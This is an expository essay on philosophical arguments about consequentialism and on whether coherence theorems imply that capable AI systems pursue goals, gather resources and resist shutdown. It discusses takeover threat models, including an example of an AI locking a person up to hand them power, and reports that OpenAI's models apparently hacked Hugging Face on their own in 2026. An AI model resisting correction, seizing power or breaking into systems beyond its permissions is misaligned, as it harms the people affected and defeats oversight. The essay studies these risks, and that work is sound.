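- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, y is never right when x is available.

A rule against breaking one's own promises violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world only Abe breaks a promise and in another only Bert does. Under the rule, each should choose the world where the other breaks his promise, so no single ranking of the worlds supports both choices. Rewards on rooms had the same problem with the robot that had to go to room X from A and to room Y from B.

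Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a version of utilitarianism in which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. The table shows two choices, each with three options.

| Total well-being | First choice (at least 96 needed) | Second choice (at least 80 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Right | Not available |
| 100 | Right | Right |
| 80 | Wrong | Right |
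| 60 | Not available | Wrong |

In the first choice, the world with 100 is right and the world with 80 is wrong, so any suitable ranking must put 100 above 80. In the second choice, both are right, so the ranking must put them equal, but no ranking can do both. As with the polite guest, whether an option is acceptable depends on which other options are available.

We could again split the outcomes, so that "80 when 120 was available" is a different world from "80 when the best was 100". We could also give each person a separate ranking. Brown answers that there would then be too many suitable rankings. For example, ranking Abe's keeping his promise above Bert's keeping his, or the reverse, would make no difference to anybody's choices, because nobody ever chooses between the two from both points of view. Brown's definition requires exactly one ranking, since consequentialism is supposed to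 be the view that we should maximize *the* good.

A defender of the equivalence thesis can drop this requirement, since it is not obvious why there has to be only one suitable ranking if they all give the same verdicts. Brown's proof is more persuasive as an account of what the defender gives up by doing so. Consequentialism excludes some familiar theories if the ranking is fixed, but far fewer if the ranking can vary with the agent and the menu, which makes it a correspondingly weaker claim.

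Theories with moral dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Suppose someone has made promises they cannot all keep and, under the theory, breaking a promise is always wrong. Every option is then wrong, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top. Dreier replies that such theories are implausible, so the equivalence thesis need not cover them. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. This ranking is not transitive, and the approach fails when there are only two options, because each would have to rank above the other.

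Brown considers these limits good news for consequentialism because they show that it isn't empty. The limits also let opponents of consequentialism avoid the odd-sounding claim that we should sometimes do less good than we could. Opponents can instead say that there is no single "good" for everyone to maximize.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

A theory and its perfect counterpart may still be different theories. Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint a red house blue. If the painter instead builds a blue but otherwise identical house next door, the first house is still red. Similarly, a theory that forbids promise-breaking may make no claims about which outcomes are good, even though its counterpart makes such claims.

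Dreier thinks the difference is only one of notation, as when we describe the same temperature as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. In both theories, what counts against Abe's act is that it breaks his promise, and this has the same weight. The consequentialist adds that the outcome is therefore worse relative to Abe. Dreier argues that our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content to be separated from the idea of what we should choose. If so, the addition gives us nothing new to disagree about. Mark Schroeder's objection to consequentializing also supports Dreier here. Schroeder argues that "better relative to Abe" is a technical term that we don't understand before we have a theory. Such a term can hardly add an independent reason why the act is wrong.

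The best argument on the other side is that people can agree on every verdict but disagree about what would change it. Suppose two people think we should always maximize pleasure, one because she believes a perfectly good God wants us to, and the other because he believes pleasure is what makes outcomes good. If both became convinced that God wanted us to torture children, the first would have to conclude that torture was right, while the second would have no reason to change any verdict. This difference matters even if God is necessarily good, which would make the case impossible and mean that the theories never disagree about a possible act. People do change their minds about what is necessary, and these two would then revise their views differently.

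W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt made a related objection to consequentialism in the early 20th century. They thought that if breaking a promise is bad at all, it is bad because it is wrong, so its badness cannot explain why it is wrong. Christopher Howard gives a newer version, in which the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is the value of the person you would kill. If you refuse because you should prefer outcomes in which you are not a killer, the refusal seems to be about your own innocence.

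Portmore replies that the victim's value can explain why you should prefer not to kill, and that this preference can explain why killing is wrong. Because this explanation begins with the victim, it answers the charge of self-indulgence. But a Kantian can go directly from the victim's value to the wrongness of killing, so Portmore must still show why the preference is needed.

Another argument against Dreier is that two theories can rank outcomes the same way and still disagree about what to do. In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, acceptable things if you raise neither, and dreadful things if you raise only the left. You are free to raise both, but you know that if you raise the left, you won't raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that you should not raise your left arm, because the result would be dreadful, while others conclude that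 you should, because raising it is part of the best thing you can do. Both groups rank the outcomes identically, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" can't mean the same thing. Shyam Nair argues that treating the disagreement as one about outcomes would require attributing a very implausible ranking to one side.

Portmore's approach also bases the ranking on something other than the verdicts, namely our opinions about what people should prefer. These can differ from our opinions about what people should do. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, he should perhaps save the larger group, but a parent whose child is in the smaller group should prefer that he save the smaller group. Such opinions can also conflict with a moral theory. Suppose the theory requires a mother to turn her daughter in to the police, but we think she should prefer the outcome in which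 she doesn't. A ranking copied from the theory's verdicts would put turning her in first, but Portmore would have to give up either the verdict or the opinion about what the mother should prefer.

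## Judging arguments from coherence to goal-directedness

Some predictions about machines also depend on whether "an apple after two trades" may count as a different outcome from "an apple". Since the late 2000s, several writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals because it will not let anyone exploit it. The argument has three steps.

1. A capable agent does not make choices that predictably cost it something it values and gain it nothing.
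2. An agent that makes no such choices looks like a maximizer of expected utility.
3. An agent that looks like a maximizer of expected utility pursues goals, so it will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

Coherence arguments, such as the money pump, are meant to support step 2. Most of the debate is about what else we need to reach step 3.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) assumes a system that already has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, and predicts how it will change. Omohundro argues that the system will want to be rational, because inconsistent preferences make it lose resources without any benefit. It will therefore turn its goals into a utility function, and then protect that function from modification.

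Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019) also specifies what its agents want. In one example, a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. If the administrator spends $1 million on a treatment that saves one life but refuses to fund others that would each save a life for $100,000, the budget is wasteful by the administrator's own standard, because the same money could save ten lives. Yudkowsky grants that an agent may prefer some apples to others. The theorems apply once the agent has settled which things it prefers.

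Yudkowsky predicts that strong and general optimization will remove any inconsistency in an AI that is obvious enough for people to foresee, so we should be unable to name in advance a mistake of this kind that a highly optimized agent will make. He allows for exceptions, such as a powerful system that runs a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computing resources and never gets to improve itself.

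Neither Shah nor Yudkowsky derives goals from intelligence alone. Shah complained that many readers thought the theorems showed that intelligence alone implies goals, and that some of Yudkowsky's talks and essays encouraged this belief.

### Shah's objection

If utilities can depend on whole histories, step 2 does not exclude any behavior, because a compliance reward can make any deterministic policy optimal. Step 3 therefore does not follow from step 2. If it did, the twitching robot would also gather resources and resist shutdown. Shah gives another example, an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". Nobody can exploit this agent, because it isn't trying to keep anything.

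Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities, and in that world only the ordering of outcomes matters. Someone making the coherence argument would have to infer that an AI threatens humanity from the fact that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

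Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, a list of every pairwise choice has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. If they also satisfy the other axioms, ten numbers are enough to predict the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem allows any ten numbers, and the danger depends on which outcomes get the high ones.

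Shah concedes that an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it would probably pursue goals, because a function that somebody can write down is fairly simple, and simple functions tend to favor recognizable outcomes. Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitcher. But these are facts about designers, and they don't follow from the theorems.

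### States, trajectories and the round trip

One way to give step 2 some content is to restrict what utilities can depend on. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) compares utilities over states of the world at a moment with utilities over entire trajectories. The test case is a traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco.

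A traveler with utilities over trajectories may like round trips. But if the reward depends only on the current city, minus the fares, repeating the trip cannot be optimal when staying put is an option. A traveler who stops in a city with the highest reward of the three earns at least as much at every later step and saves $50 each time.

However, this restriction also excludes goals that seem sensible. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened, because records can vanish or be false. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. No theorem requires preferences to be about snapshots, and Ngo thinks people's preferences often aren't.

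The restriction also depends on describing the state coarsely. The returning traveler is older, remembers the trip and may have sunburn. These details are already part of the full state, so a state-only reward can favor the round trip.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and rely on the informal idea of goal-directedness. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but kept the general conclusion. A commenter suggested repairing formal coherence by treating two histories as the same outcome if no person, organism or other optimizing process is likely to care about the difference. Nobody cares which arbitrary pattern a robot twitches in, so no utility function on these coarser outcomes could single out its actual pattern.

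The repair works only because it assumes that an AI will care about the kinds of things other optimizers care about. That may well be true of systems people train for useful work, but an AI could satisfy the axioms equally well without caring about those things.

### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that Shah was attacking a claim Yudkowsky had not made. Kosoy reads the theorems as showing that expected-utility maximization is the right model for an agent that we already assume to have goals. Kosoy accepts that coherence theorems do not imply goal-directed behavior, but thinks goal-directed agents matter anyway because they are the main source of danger and might also be our best protection from dangerous systems. Kosoy also thinks that even a system nobody designed to have goals could develop them.

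This is a good defense of the theorems, and it fits Omohundro's paper well. But it turns step 3 into a premise, so predicting that capable systems will have goals requires another argument.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes counting a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer, much like the comparison of agents and devices. By that test, a chess program has a goal and the twitching robot does not. The comment's author expects most systems more intelligent than we are to be like the chess program.

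Shah replied that this definition proves too much. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it is trying to do something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The author answered that the danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the best model describes, so a mouse can have goals without being a threat. That answer is reasonable, but the argument now depends entirely on the expectation about highly intelligent systems, which is a forecast about what will predict them best. We would have to check that forecast against actual systems.

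### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace objects that Shah treats the question as one of logic, when coherence may leave every behavior possible but still make some much more likely. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behavior.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access and can't attend the morning classes. If the mechanism inside the program favors gym access and saving money but weighs them differently each time, the program has a reason to change, even though we could say that it likes this sequence of purchases.

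Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to move once the argument ends.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent sometimes buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sometimes sells one for ten, losing five blue balls each time it does both. A company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks similarly wastes effort. A natural correction for the trading agent is to settle on a price of about twelve. It then wastes less, so it has more effect on whatever it was already promoting. The agent could also become coherent by acquiring a taste for exactly the sequence of trades it was going to make, but few processes of correction would lead there.

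The pressure has clear limits. An agent that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inconsistency to correct. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely losses are large enough to matter to it.
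- It responds to them by becoming more coherent, instead of concluding, say, that losing money must be good.
- It can change its own preferences.

Designers or users who can alter the system may exert similar pressure. Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are, and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the preferences the argument requires. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters. Health points are related to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if we could prove that good triage requires something like health points, we would have learned a lot about medicine,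 even without a full account of injury.

Both are right about different uses. A single score can help us compare an agent's choices even if we don't know how the agent makes them. But Grace's argument needs some account of the mechanism, because the pressure comes from a conflict inside the agent, and two agents can behave identically even if only one has that conflict.

Grace and Shah ended up with similar views. They distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, such as one with several conflicting urges, from an agent that pursues goals systematically. Shah accepted that coherence could push the first kind toward the second, though neither knew how strongly. Shah doubted that an intelligent system must have even weak goals to begin with.

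### Resources and untaken choices

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought it misleading to say that all behavior can be rationalized as expected-utility maximization. The theorems connect utility with resources and outcomes, and they are trivial only if we choose these in an uninteresting way. In Wentworth's example, an *E. coli* bacterium spends three units of energy to reach five units of sugar, but ignores another five units of sugar that it could reach for one unit of energy. If energy is the resource and sugar the outcome, the bacterium is wasteful however we describe its path.

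A biologist can therefore use the theorems to make testable predictions about bacteria. If the predictions fail, evolution may have selected for something other than sugar. Shah agreed that the relevant resources are often obvious for a particular system, and Wentworth agreed that the theorems alone do not rule out useful systems without goals.

Wentworth also argued that the theorems have more content if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. Shah accepted this, but the extra knowledge is not enough, because a compliance reward also fits a complete policy. That knowledge becomes useful once we have fixed the outcomes, because we can then ask whether the bacterium would take the sugar that requires less energy if we moved it.

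### Whether the theorems exist

In February 2023, Elliott Thornley raised a different problem with the move from step 1 to step 2. Authors often write as if some theorem proved that an agent that doesn't fit expected-utility maximization is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and argued that none of them proves this.

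Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from axioms and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness.

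Completeness is therefore the axiom that matters most here. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If a dollar makes no difference, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A money pump for such a person would work as follows.

1. They have the egg and can swap it for the album. They have no preference, so they may accept.
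2. They can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. They again have no preference, so they may accept.
3. They now have the egg and one dollar less than they could have had.

Thornley answers with a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has given up the egg keeps the album rather than taking the egg minus a dollar. The rule does not force them to act against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

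This holds more generally. Suppose the rule excludes option B because it is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and the agent prefers B to C, the only other option. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so an agent that knew which offers were coming would not have turned A down.

The rule requires memory, because whether the person may take the egg minus a dollar depends on what they had before. A reward for following the rule could still make this behavior optimal, but it would not represent the person's preferences. A utility function must either rank one of the egg and the album above the other or value them equally, and the person does neither.

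Shah replied that there are coherence theorems and gave a simple one: if an agent has a price for every swap between two situations, and no series of swaps can pump money out of it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Giving the agent a price for every swap assumes that its preferences are complete, but every theorem has assumptions, and people often omit some when stating a theorem in words. Thornley agreed that an agent with complete, transitive preferences must look like an expected-utility maximizer if it avoids dominated strategies, but said the usual statement is false without those conditions.

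Other critics found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for an example of a powerful and useful system without complete preferences. Defenders of incomplete preferences pointed out that comparing every pair of options takes time and computation, and that an agent that filled in its missing preferences carelessly could end up with circular ones.

Thornley's objection is sound against the common wording, but it gives less reassurance about AI than it may seem to. The owner of the egg still prefers more money to less and acts on that preference. An AI system could likewise be unable to rank many things and still pursue some outcomes relentlessly. Shah's objection would remain even if every capable agent had complete preferences, because those preferences could be about histories.

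### Training that grades outcomes

The most recent exchange followed a security breach in the summer of 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moon (2026) reported on July 22, in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, that OpenAI's models were responsible. Yudkowsky later mentioned the breach in a comment on Shah's essay, arguing that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice.

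Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning usually bases rewards on later outcomes. A strategy that runs in circles earns less reward, so training removes it, just as natural selection removes animals that waste their energy. An AI with an overwhelming preference for trading fruit in a circle is conceivable, but training would not produce one. He used the breach as an illustration, since models with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too inconsistent to carry it out.

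Those who replied accepted much of this but divided it into two premises. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways people worry about. Coherence theorems bear only on the second. Those who replied thought outcome-graded training was a good reason to believe the first, especially now that developers train language models with automatic checks on whether an answer or a program is correct. But this reason depends on a prediction about how companies will train AI, which someone could dispute without disputing any theorem.

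Some of the remaining disagreement was over words, since some commenters use "coherence arguments" to mean both premises together. An imaginary stock-trading game illustrates the more substantial part. Its players are high-school students who don't care about winning and only want prices to match their favorite funny numbers. One commenter pointed out that the students would leave easy profits everywhere. Another replied that they would soon run out of money, and more consistent traders would then set the prices. The reply is right about a market, where losing money reduces a trader's influence. It applies to AI only if training or competition penalizes the preferences in question.

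How much training removes depends on what the grade measures. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point if a parcel arrives within a time limit. The direct route takes 6 steps, but the robot tends to add a 4-step loop.

| Grading | Direct route | Route with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for arriving within 8 steps | 1 | 0 |
| 1 point for arriving within 12 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point for arriving within 12 steps, minus 0.01 per step | 0.94 | 0.90 |

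If the deadline is tight or each step carries a small penalty, the loop lowers the grade, so training tends to remove it. If the deadline is loose and steps carry no penalty, the loop doesn't affect the grade and the preference can survive. Outcome-graded training therefore works against preferences that lower the grade, which is enough to exclude the circular fruit trader in most environments. It doesn't ensure that the agent cares only about outcomes. It also doesn't ensure that the agent cares about the outcomes that earned the grade, as the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests showed.

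Developers can also grade a model's conduct directly, for example by penalizing it for cheating on a test even if its final answer is right. The more they do this, the less reason there is to infer from a model's training that it cares only about outcomes.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made this gap a central theme of his writing in 2025. He calls an agent a pure consequentialist if it cares only about how the world ends up in the distant future. Other agents also care about what happens along the way or about how they act. Byrnes expects powerful AI to care a great deal about future outcomes, but he doesn't think anyone has proved that it must care about nothing else.

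The difference can matter a lot for safety. Suppose an AI wants a certain person to be in control of events, and has two plans for the next five days. It could lock the person up, gather power and hand it to them on the last day, with a 99% chance of success. Or it could leave the person in control for the first four days, with a 90% chance that they remain in control on the last.

If only the last day counts, the first plan scores 0.99 and the second 0.9, so the AI should choose the first and lock the person up. If every day counts equally, the first plan still scores 0.99 but the second scores 4.9, so the AI should choose the second. Both scoring methods satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An AI whose goal is for the person to stay in control continuously would also have much less reason to resist being corrected by them.

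Byrnes discusses two reasons to expect pure consequentialists anyway. They might outcompete other systems, or an agent's preferences about the future might gradually replace its other preferences as it reflects and changes itself. A commenter gave a version of the second reason, arguing that an AI that wants more people to survive will build successors that want the same, while an AI that only objects to committing murder itself may not object to building a successor that does. Byrnes replied that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously does not depend on who is acting, so an agent has reason to pass it on to its successors.

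Several commenters told Byrnes that Yudkowsky had never limited AI preferences to the distant future and that his utilities can cover whole trajectories. Byrnes added a caveat about Yudkowsky's views. One of these commenters also challenged Byrnes to write down exactly how an agent should weigh its different preferences, since a vague description makes it easy to imagine a favorable trade-off in every case. This is a serious challenge for anyone designing such a system, and Byrnes does not claim to have met it. But the challenge is about how hard it would be to find a safe design, and coherence alone doesn't rule one out.

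### Whether more capable models choose more consistently

If capability brings coherence, more capable language models should make more consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models many pairs of outcomes, with each outcome described in a sentence or so, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers that gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation.

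Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge fitted this description better. The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them were circular. Coin-toss answers would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Their ratings of lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the possible results.

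This supports a testable version of step 2, the claim that capable agents look like expected-utility maximizers. The researchers chose the outcomes in advance, so no one could explain away contradictory preferences by counting "an apple after two trades" as a different outcome from "an apple". The results also fit Grace's prediction, though they don't show that the models changed to avoid losses. Larger models may have learned more about which things people usually prefer.

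The experiment could not test completeness in the same way, because the models had to choose one of the options. If a model's answer depended on which option came first, averaging over both orders made the options look nearly equal. Distinguishing indifference from a preferential gap would require improving one option slightly, as with the dollar added to the egg, and checking whether the model then chose it reliably.

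Another difficulty is that a model's answers can depend on how questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the presentation of questions about values and found that leading models' answers were highly unstable. This matters because the whole argument assumes that the system has preferences to make coherent. If a change of format reverses a model's answer, consistent answers in one format may not reveal a preference that guides the model elsewhere.

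In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same problems, including science questions and programming tasks. They divided the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They call variance's share of the error "incoherence". If an agent competently pursued the wrong goal, its errors would be mostly bias.

The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error due to variance. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and in several the larger models were more incoherent. These results are evidence against a simple reading of step 1, in which models steadily lose self-defeating behavior as they become more capable. They matter most for long tasks.

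However, a larger share of variance doesn't mean a model has become less consistent overall. Suppose two models have a target value of 0.

| Model | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Stronger | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 72% |

The stronger model varies less from run to run, but its incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen even more. Variation between runs also doesn't necessarily violate the axioms, since a model could solve a problem in one run and fail in the next while always preferring a correct solution.

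The consistent answers about outcomes and the variable mistakes are both weak evidence about step 3. In *Utility Engineering*, models also answered open-ended questions, and the largest ones gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities predict choices in a new format, but the models were still answering questions and had nothing to gain or lose. A test of Yudkowsky's claim about training would compare otherwise similar models, some trained on outcomes and some on conduct, in tasks where following a preference about how to reach a result means achieving less of it.
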